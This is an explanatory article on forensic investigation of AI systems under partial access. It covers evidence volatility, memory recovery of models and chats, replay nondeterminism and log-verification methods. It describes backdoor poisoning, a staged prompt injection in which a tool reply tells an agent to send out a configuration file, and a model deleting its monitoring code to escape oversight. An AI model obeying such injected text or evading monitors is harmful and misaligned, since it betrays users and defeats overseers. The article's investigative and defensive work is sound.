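# Grey-box forensics of neural networks: what partial access to a model reveals about its past behaviour

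## What an investigator is asked and what partial access means

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after something has gone wrong, such as a drone hitting someone or an automated assistant moving money it should not have moved. Investigators want to know whether the system caused the harm, what led it to act as it did, and whether anyone built it to act that way. They rarely have everything they need. White-box access covers all of a model's internals, while black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. Most real investigations involve something in between, which investigators call grey-box access.

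*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case. A regulated financial advice firm runs an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant is an agent, which means it can act as well as talk. It looks things up in a document store, reads customers' histories and places transactions through a tool that applies policy checks. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the data used in the model's last round of training, corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in text that the agent read (a prompt injection). A model update or a weakness in the tool's authorisation could also explain what happened.

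The firm, the provider and the regulator each investigate. The firm has the prompts, the logs, the document store and a record of the tool calls, but not the model. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. This weakens the case for two of the suspected causes but not for the others. The provider has the model and the training data, and traces the steering to poisoned training examples. The regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and by the time it asks for more, the provider has updated the model. Using a substitute model, the regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether the fault lay in the original model or in what that model was given to read.

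Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose how the case ends, so it illustrates their argument but does not test it. They also rate the provider's conclusion as high confidence, although they warn elsewhere in the paper that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. Even so, the case raises a difficulty, because the party with the best evidence is also the one whose training data is under suspicion.

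### What there is to examine

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple function. The network learns the weights and constants (usually both called "weights") in training, and they stay fixed while it is in use. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* explains that without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers would amount to one linear formula.

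Suppose the input is the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the layer has two units, or neurons:

- first neuron: ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- second neuron: ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 0.1)

An image with brightnesses 0.8 and 0.5 gives 1.1 for the first neuron and −0.2 for the second, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer's activations for that image are therefore (1.1, 0). An image with brightnesses 0.2 and 0.9 gives activations of (0, 0.8) with the same weights. A last neuron adds half the first activation to twice the second, and a device acts whenever the total exceeds 1. The device acts on the second image, which scores 1.6, but not on the first, which scores 0.55.

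An investigator who recovers only this toy network's activations, (0, 0.8), cannot tell which image produced them, because brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.8 also produce that pair. With all the weights but no record of the run, the investigator could work out that the device acts only when the second pixel is clearly brighter than the first, but not whether it ever received such an image.

Real networks do this with millions or billions of weights. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which every layer adds its own contribution to that list, so the state at any depth is the starting list plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and often read a language model's activations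 there.

Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, see some advantage in this structure. Ordinary software of similar ability tends to contain hand-written algorithms with tangled, problem-specific control flow, whereas a deep network runs a few standard operations in a fixed order, so its calculation is easy to follow. The numbers are hard to interpret, however, because the network learned its behaviour from training data and no programmer wrote it down.

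Agents also leave a second body of evidence, the transcript, which is the stored record of a run's prompts, reasoning text, actions and tool outputs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, analysed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, and judged its session transcripts the richest single source of evidence in the system. The transcripts record each tool call with its arguments and result. Some also contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts. OpenClaw stores only what the model's provider sends, so the provider determines how much of this text is kept. For leading models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, Gruber and Hilgert found summaries and encrypted signatures in place of the verbatim text. They also warn that repeating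 a run with identical inputs may not leave identical traces, because the model, its surroundings and the accumulated context all shape each step.

### The three questions

An investigator may be asked whether a particular system made the decisions in question. Sometimes the records are enough to answer this. When they aren't and there are several suspects, Schneider and Breitinger propose comparing how likely the model is to have made the observed decisions with how likely other models are to have made them. This requires a reference model, which can be a comparable model known to be untampered or an earlier version of the suspect. It also requires some assurance that the model being examined is the one that was running at the time, which the regulator in the financial case lacked.

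*What in the input or the model led to the action?* An investigator can search the records for causes in the input, such as a planted instruction or a corrupted document. Causes in the model are harder to identify because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently. One may rely on a sound rule and the other on a brittle shortcut, and the difference doesn't show in their outputs until conditions change.

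With agents, this question becomes partly one about motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, and was perhaps trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter. The post counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The action alone does not show which of these happened, and *Model Incrimination*, the research paper on the same problem, starts from that difficulty.

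*Did someone build it to do this?* Schneider and Breitinger call a system malicious by design if someone trained, built or altered it to carry out a harmful act. Their examples include a delivery drone whose vision system someone has retrained to release its parcel on sight of a particular person, as well as over a landing zone. An attacker who fools a sound model with a crafted input has not made it malicious by design, because the system is unchanged. The term also doesn't cover a model that picked up a harmful tendency in training without anyone intending it. In the financial case, it applies if someone poisoned the training data to produce the steering, even if the provider had no part in it. An attacker can also put an unmodified, general-purpose model inside a malicious product, so finding nothing wrong with the model does not rule out a malicious system.

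### Where the field came from, and its neighbours

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave the field its name and its first working definition, as a branch of digital forensics concerned with evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They divided it by whether the evidence is in the training process and its data, the hardware and software underneath, the application around the model, or the model itself. For evidence in the model itself, they listed "model ballistics", which means identifying a model's type and maker, and "model malware forensics", which means looking for hidden triggers and for models trained to act maliciously. Besides the three questions above, they also asked who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented the failure. These two questions are partly legal, and answering them depends on answering the technical ones first.

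Baggili and Behzadan use "AI forensics" to mean the examination of an AI system. The name causes some confusion because many writers use it for investigators' use of AI as a tool in ordinary casework, for instance to spot deepfake videos or estimate a person's age from a photograph.

Auditing before release is closer to forensics and shares many of its techniques. An auditor looks for faults that may not exist and can choose the tests. A forensic investigator has to explain a particular event that has already happened, and must expect someone with an interest in the outcome to attack the explanation. Live monitoring supplies much of the evidence, but engineers keep logs to run a service and may not have protected them against tampering or kept them long enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* places forensics at the last stage of a monitoring system, where the most suspicious incidents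 get slow and expensive follow-up.

### Two meanings of grey-box

The word "grey-box" has two meanings in this literature, and they describe almost opposite situations.

Schneider and Breitinger assume that the investigator has the suspect system and can run it, but has no source code and no gradients, which measure how a small change to each number inside the network would change its output. The investigator can read values from memory during a run. Schneider and Breitinger assume that these values appear in a jumbled order, with the outputs of three neighbouring layers mixed together, but that each value stays in the same place from run to run. The investigator can also feed in chosen inputs, for example by replacing a drone's camera. This access allows the investigator to examine the system, but there may be little or no record of the incident.

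Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a grey-box investigator as someone who has a system's records but cannot inspect the model's internals. The typical case is a company that deploys someone else's model and keeps the logs, prompts, document store and tool traces, but has neither the weights nor the training data. They consider this the most common position in practice.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "grey-box" roughly as Schneider and Breitinger do, for limited access to inner workings such as activations or output probabilities. They put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with documentation and source code, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun count it as part of white-box access. An investigator who has a model's weights but not its training data, as is usual with open-weight models, therefore has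 white-box access under the first definition but not the second. Grey-box forensics in the broad sense covers investigators who have memory values without code, records without weights, or weights without training data.

Roughly, each kind of access can settle the following.

| What the investigator holds | Did this system do it? | What led to the action? | Did someone build it to do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
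| Inputs and outputs only | Shows what the current version does; the version at the time may differ | Hints from varying the input; causes in model and input look alike | Only if a test happens to set off the harmful act |
| Logs, prompts and tool traces, no weights | Usually, if logging was on | Good for causes in prompts, documents and tools | Indirectly, by ruling out causes outside the model |
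| Activations from new runs, no code or gradients | Partly: whether it responds to things connected with the incident | Which features of an input it responds to | Circumstantial evidence, stronger with a reference model |
| Weights, no training data | Good if the recorded input survives and gives the same output again | Can alter activations and measure the effect | Signs of tampering, clearest against a reference model; little on who did it |
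| Weights, training data and full records | Strongest | Can test causes in both model and input | Can trace behaviour to training examples, approximately |

More access does not always give better answers, so the table is not a ranking. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran experiments in which investigator agents had to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result concerns the second question, and the test favoured transcripts because the causes being tested were pieces of text. It has less bearing on whether someone planted a behaviour that never appears in the transcript. Still, a firm with good logs but no access to the weights may be able to investigate more effectively than it expects.

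Access also depends partly on negotiation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts what an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. It notes that developers and deployers may hold material that nobody else can see, which they can attach to an incident report or keep ready for investigators who ask. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate option for weights, called de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This would have let the regulator examine the financial assistant's internals if the provider had kept the old version. It would not have recovered the activations from the original run, which the hardware may overwrite within a single request.

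## What evidence survives an incident and how it is collected

Some evidence about an AI system lasts for years, and some disappears before the system finishes answering. Investigators of ordinary computers face the same problem, so they first collect whatever will disappear soonest. RFC 3227, an internet guideline, sets out the usual order, from the processor and main memory to archived backups. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers.

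### The nine layers

The context window is all the input a language model has when it produces its next token, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the software has retrieved. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for each token already processed, so the model doesn't have to compute them again.

| Layer, most volatile first | What it could show | How long it lasts | Who normally holds it |
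|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator (GPU) memory: activations, key-value cache | What the model was computing when it acted | Often less than one request | Whoever runs the hardware |
| 2. Assembled context window | Exactly what the model read, including planted instructions | One request, unless someone logs it | Whoever runs the serving software |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | What the agent sent and received | Moments, unless a capture is running | Whoever runs the network |
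| 4. Main memory of the host machine | The state of the agent software, recent tool calls | Until new data overwrites it or the power goes off | Whoever runs the machine |
| 5. Serving logs | Which requests arrived and where the service sent them | As long as the operator keeps them | Deploying firm and provider, each for its own part |
| 6. Document store | Whether a retrieved document was corrupt | Changes with every update | Deploying firm |
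| 7. Agent traces and agent memory | Which actions the agent took and what it carried over from earlier sessions | Long, if the software saves them | Deploying firm |
| 8. Weights and saved checkpoints | Whether someone altered the model | Long, for those who have them | Provider |
| 9. Training data and training records | Where a behaviour came from | Longest | Original developer |

Investigators should first collect the most volatile evidence within reach, even if less volatile evidence would be more useful. The firm in the invented financial case should copy its document store before negotiating with the provider over the weights. For the top three layers, logging or capture usually has to be running before the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the recovery of accelerator memory "largely aspirational" with current tools.

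They also point out that the top layers are gone by the time anyone notices the harm, while the provider or original developer holds the bottom layers, which often reveal the most about the cause. So the party that suffers first usually has the least access to the evidence that would best explain the incident. This is most true when the fault is in the model, since the firm's own records may be enough to trace a planted instruction.

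Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose this order but have not tested their workflow on a body of real investigations. The order also fits some systems badly. It ranks weights as stable, which is right for a model that a provider trains once and serves to everyone, but some devices keep learning after they leave the factory. The manufacturer's copy then no longer matches the model that caused the accident, and the only copy of that model may be in the device's memory.

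### Recovering a model from memory

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes AiP, a system that recovers a model from a computer's memory and runs it again in a laboratory. AiP starts from two memory images, which are copies of the contents of main memory and GPU memory at one moment.

A program that uses TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two most popular toolkits for neural networks, represents its model as a tree of objects. The model is the root, the layers are branches, and the tips are blocks of numbers called tensors, which include the weights. To find the root, AiP first uses the operating system's list of running programs to locate the right Python process. It then finds that process's garbage collector, which tracks objects so that it can free unused ones. AiP searches the tracked objects, sometimes more than 300,000, for one that looks like a network, checking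 first its name (such as "ResNet") and then its contents.

AiP walks down the tree from the root and notes each layer's name, shape and number of weights. The first layer of one test network, for instance, should have a tensor of shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, which makes 864 weights. In PyTorch, stored memory addresses lead from the layer to its tensor. In TensorFlow, that chain of addresses is incomplete, so AiP searches memory for tensors with the right name and shape, then discards any that have invalid addresses or that the program has already released. In one large network, it discarded 849 such tensors.

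The weights are often in GPU memory, stored as long runs of numbers with nothing to mark the boundaries between layers. The information needed to locate those boundaries is all in main memory, and AiP uses the addresses it finds there to split the weights into layers.

The last stage is rehosting. The old memory addresses are not valid in a new process, so AiP builds an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's machine, copies the recovered numbers into plain arrays and loads them into the new model.

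In 2024, Oygenblik and colleagues used this method to recover and rehost all 30 models they tried. These were five designs, each built in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch. The largest had 94,583,573 weights, which is small compared with today's language models. Every rehosted model scored exactly the same on test data as the deployed one. Recovery took between 74 seconds and nearly six hours.

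They also took snapshots every five minutes while two models went on learning, and partway through they began feeding in poisoned images to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger. In one model the trigger's success rate jumped from almost nothing to 98 per cent by the first snapshot after the poisoning began, and it stayed there when clean training resumed. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. An investigator who had a series of snapshots like this could date an attack.

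### What the recovered model is good for

Oygenblik and colleagues argue that recovering a model is worthwhile because white-box tests find things that black-box tests miss. In their simulation, an attacker slowly poisons a self-driving car's sign-reading model so that it reads a marked sign as a speed limit. One investigator tests the car's model from outside with AEVA, a black-box method. Another recovers the model with AiP and applies Neural Cleanse, a white-box method that searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class.

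The simulation covered 24 poisoned models and eight clean ones. (The paper's text gives the number of backdoors as 32, but eight of the 32 rows in its table are clean models.) Neural Cleanse flagged the speed-limit class in all 24 poisoned models, and in four of them it also flagged a class that had no backdoor. AEVA detected no backdoors, and its highest score for the speed-limit class was 2.572, below the 4.0 needed to declare one. AEVA took 41 to 58 hours per model, while Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half.

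This comparison covers one black-box method, one white-box method and one set of road signs, so it can't settle which kind of test is better in general. Neural Cleanse flagged the speed-limit class even in nine of the poisoned models where the trigger worked less than 13 per cent of the time, including one where it worked only 1.3 per cent of the time. The method may be very sensitive, or it may tend to flag that class in any model. The table shows no detections for the clean models, which favours the first explanation, but it also leaves their running times blank, so it isn't clear that anyone ran the tests on them.

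AiP needs a complete memory image and an ordinary, undisguised toolkit. It doesn't work on a secure enclave (a protected region of memory) unless the investigator can first copy what is inside. Oygenblik and colleagues copied GPU memory using a debugging feature that halts the program, which may not be available on a seized device.

AiP is also consistent with the pessimism about accelerator memory, because weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the program keeps the model loaded there, while activations do not. AiP can extract a buffer of input pixels, but Oygenblik and colleagues use the buffer only to learn what format the model expects.

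### Deleted conversations and missing logs

In 2026 part of the same group, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, extended the method to language models. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* covers ten Android apps that run a small language model entirely on the phone, so no company has a log of the conversation. In each test the researchers fed the model invented project notes until the conversation passed 1,000 tokens, deleted the chat in the app and then copied the app's memory.

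The tool ORISA takes the model file from the phone's storage and the conversation from its memory. Deleting a chat removes the app's pointers to the conversation but does not wipe the data. ORISA finds the key-value cache and the token numbers, which convert directly back into text. The apps kept only the latest 256 or 512 tokens in the context window. ORISA recovered all of these and, on average, about 38 per cent of the older tokens that had dropped out of the window.

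It can then load everything into a fresh session, where an investigator can question the model about the deleted chat. Xu and colleagues asked the original and rehosted sessions the same 450 questions and got the same number of right and wrong answers from each set. They conclude that investigators can treat a rehosted session's answers as credible evidence, which seems too strong. The test included 150 questions about things nobody had told the model. The original sessions answered 26 of these with invented facts, including a client passphrase, and so did the rehosted ones. Rehosting therefore reproduces the model's confabulations (plausible but false statements) along with its memories. The answers are at most leads to check against the recovered text, which is good evidence.

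The method also depends on seizing the phone while the app is still running. Xu and colleagues did not attempt the harder case of a data centre, where one model serves many users across many chips. There the provider already has the weights on disk, but the record of the model's inputs could be lost.

For agents, main memory can also fill gaps in the record of actions. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for requests and replies. Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) found in *With or Without Logs* that these messages stay in memory as plain text. Their tool, MCPRecon, searches for phrases common to such messages, checks that the surrounding text is valid and matches each request to its reply by ID number. It recovered traces of all 18 test prompts when each set-up ran separately, and of 12 when two agent programs shared a machine and the researchers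 copied its memory once at the end. A missing trace therefore doesn't prove that the agent didn't make the call. The order of calls can also be uncertain, because messages may lack timestamps and programs don't have to number them in sequence.

Satter and colleagues also staged an attack in which a weather tool behaved normally for three calls, then inserted an instruction in its fourth reply for the agent to read a configuration file and send the contents back inside another weather request. The user saw little more than a note that the agent had read a file and what looked like a repeated query. The protocol messages are much more useful to an investigator because they connect the planted instruction and the outgoing data to a particular tool.

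### What to store so that a run can be repeated

Memory forensics is a fallback for when nobody saved the records needed to repeat an agent's run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the transcript of the agent's messages and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for repeating a run. The transcript has to cover the whole context window, including any retrieved documents. The snapshots are needed because an agent reads and changes files as it works. For example, if an agent deleted a monitoring script, testing whether it would have deleted a harmless file in the same place requires the folder as it was just before the deletion.

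A rerun also needs the model to respond as it did the first time. For this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the model version, the inference settings, the random seed and any routing, since a service may send different requests to different models. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. With the wrong temperature, an action that was common under the original settings may hardly ever appear. The version name in a log is only the provider's claim about which model ran, which is a problem for anyone trying to replay a decision.

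Live external services are harder to preserve, because an investigator can't restore a website or a bank account to its earlier state. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the tools' replies. That would make a rerun possible, but the agent would be reacting to invented data wherever the real data is missing.

Investigators must also be able to show that nobody changed the records after collection. The standard method is to compute a hash of each file at collection and log every handover. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. This method works for weights and exported logs, but a document store keeps changing, so the firm can only save a dated copy, which may already differ from what the agent read.

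An investigator may not know which files a program leaves on a personal computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) addresses this problem for Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs for running models locally. The method is to copy the disk of a clean machine, install the program, download some models and then compare the disk with the copy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

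The European Union's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they functioned. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

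Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the deployer takes over this duty if it cannot reach the provider. The same article says that until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the financial case, the provider updated the model before the regulator asked for more evidence.

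The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its requirements to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An investigator has to establish which timetable applied on the day of the incident before assuming that the logs exist.

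These duties also might not apply to the financial assistant, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice. Where they do apply, they mainly improve the log layer. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, the Act doesn't define any way of proving which model version produced a given behaviour. A provider could probably comply with it and still lack the file snapshots and sampling settings needed for a rerun.

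### Standing access for outsiders

Independent researchers have mostly depended on whatever access a company chose to give them. In late 2026, two leading developers began embedding some of these researchers in their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

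METR's earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's view of its own models using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact any of it from the text. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a partial disagreement, judging it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The right to disclose redactions would be valuable in a forensic report, because readers need to know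 that evidence was withheld before they can discount a conclusion that rests on it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request that publication be delayed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, including while OpenAI uses the models internally.

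These agreements cover the assessment of models and safeguards, and the incident investigations of 2026 had separate terms. Still, an embedded team with working access to logs and checkpoints could start investigating an incident before the evidence is lost. How much it could do would depend on the scope of its agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot fell short of the promise.

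On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo had complained that OpenAI narrowed its project. The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, but its agreement allows it to explain publicly the conditions it worked under.

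## Replaying a recorded decision and recovering a missing input

An investigator who has both the log and the model can replay a decision by running the model again on the recorded input and checking whether it gives the recorded output. A match suggests that the log records this model's behaviour. A mismatch could mean that someone altered the log or swapped the model, but it also happens when neither has been changed.

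### Why the same model gives different answers

The simplest cause is random sampling, which usually makes two runs differ unless both use the same random seed. Setting the temperature to zero removes this cause, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Outputs can still differ because computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions.

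Suppose the financial assistant is about to write either "approve" or "decline", and the computer keeps three significant digits. The model's score for "decline" is 10.1. Its score for "approve" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the computer starts from 10.0 and adds the contributions one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, and "decline" wins. If it adds the four contributions first, it gets 0.16, the total rounds to 10.2, and "approve" wins. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so the rest of the text changes too, and the assistant goes on to call the payment tool in one run and to explain to the client why it can't make the payment in the other.

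Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a real case of this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the two answers diverged at that word. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the length of the answer to a given maths problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The variation nearly vanished when they replaced 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit. This helps less with a run already made in 16-bit arithmetic, because the stable 32-bit answer may differ from the logged one.

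The order of the additions depends mostly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a chip repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result each time, but that multiplying one row of numbers alone gives a different result from multiplying it as part of a large batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time, and almost no logs record that number. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs.

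A few reruns may not reveal that a model's output depends on how requests are batched. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran the same prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58.

The serving software also affects a model's output. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, settings and hardware fixed and changed only the program that ran the model. One model's score on a set of maths problems differed by 16.6 percentage points between the best and worst programs. In another test, the success rate of attempts to talk a model into harmful answers varied by 8.9 points. Some of the differences came from default settings rather than rounding, so an investigator can correct for them if the log records the program and its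 version. The log also needs to include the number format. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit formats on identical hardware, and between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different outputs.

Finally, the output may have come from a different model. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and intermediaries route requests among many suppliers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were inconsistent with the published weights.

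Operators can prevent part of this. Thinking Machines describes routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode for reproducible outputs. Such routines make exact replay possible if the hardware and software also stay the same, but the operator must already be using them when the incident happens.

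### Checking a log without an exact replay

Rounding rarely changes the chosen token when its score is well ahead of the others. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that batch-related changes are rare and occur where the top two scores are nearly tied. Rechecking only the 18.56 per cent of steps with the narrowest leads made Llama 3.1 8B's outputs fully repeatable. A verifier can therefore use the size of the lead to tell rounding from substitution.

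The verifier feeds the model the prompt and the recorded output together instead of letting it generate a new answer. At each position, the model computes its scores for the next token given the recorded text up to that point. A near-tie between tokens early in the text then causes one mismatch without affecting the rest of the comparison. This method is also fast because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once.

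Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, needs only the log, the weights, the settings and the random seed. Much serving software samples by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total, and the seed determines the noise. For each token *i* the verifier computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. It then subtracts the total for the recorded token from the highest total. If the recorded token is the one that the verifier would have picked, the difference is zero. In the example above (at temperature zero, so without noise), a log containing "approve" would give a difference of 0.1 if the verifier's own sum came to 10.0, and rounding explains that. A logged word with a score of 4.0 would give 6.1, which rounding would not explain. The verifier caps extreme values, averages over many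 tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on various chips.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens at detecting 4-bit quantisation, which stores the weights with far fewer digits to save money. Detecting 8-bit rounding of the key-value cache alone took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When honest runs of the largest model came from a mixture of chips, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

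These numbers are a problem for incident work because the decision under investigation may be a tool call of 30 tokens. The verifier would have to test the rest of the transcript, or other logs from the same service and day, and infer that the tool call came from the same model. If nobody kept the seed, the verifier can measure how improbable the recorded tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting changes such as quantisation this way takes five to ten times as much text. A dishonest provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until the average looks right.

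### Fingerprints stored during the run

Activations carry more information than tokens, so a service can make checking much easier by saving a few of them. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) save the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations, once every 32 tokens. They choose the largest because rounding errors mostly affect small values. They encode the positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations.

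The verifier recomputes the activations from the log and compares the 128 largest values with those in the polynomial. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a string of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ by too much on average.

Ong and colleagues saw at most 28 mismatched exponents with the right model and prompt, even across different chips and software, and at least 125 with the wrong model. Adding hidden system prompts, including a short one that told the model to praise tacos in every answer, caused at least 67 mismatches. TOPLOC made no errors in their tests, which could matter when the log shows an innocent prompt but the model received extra instructions.

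The tests mostly covered large changes. Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit arithmetic is hard to tell from 16-bit, and that small prompt edits or slight further training are much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold failed to detect subtle changes such as quantisation. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix, then measures the distance between the provider's numbers and the verifier's. It detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two tokens. None of these results covers light poisoned training, one of the suspected causes in the financial case. A verifier holding the clean weights might well pass a log that the poisoned model produced.

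Activation fingerprints also can't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write anything, run the real model over that text to get the activations, and pass the check. Token-DiFR makes this harder, because each word has to be close to what the seed would have selected.

Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation would be stronger, but Ong and colleagues estimate that an existing scheme would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. Two papers from 2026 reduce the computation by checking samples. *IMMACULATE* audits selected requests against a full-precision run inside a secure enclave. Its tests target quantisation and model swaps, such as an 8-billion-weight Llama in place of the 70-billion version. *Seal, Then Sample* has the provider commit to a record of its calculation before the auditor chooses which parts it must prove, and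 covers models of up to 70 billion weights. Sampling suits a regulator monitoring a service over months, but it could easily miss a single request that caused harm.

### Model-version attestation

All these checks compare a log with a particular set of weights. If the provider supplies both after the incident, it could have run a different model over the prompts and written a new log to match. The check would then pass even though the investigator was examining the wrong model.

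Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model-version attestation. They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, document-store contents and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log doesn't provide that link. A hash of the weights, deposited with an independent party before the incident and combined with fingerprints from the run, would come much closer, but investigators would still need a dated copy of the document store.

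Without attestation, every later finding about the model depends on the unproved assumption that the weights being examined are the ones that ran during the incident. An investigator might find a hidden trigger in the weights, or activations that suggest deception, but the provider could have introduced the fault after the incident. The provider could also have removed a fault that was there at the time. Even skilful analysis of the weights can't show whether they were the ones in use.

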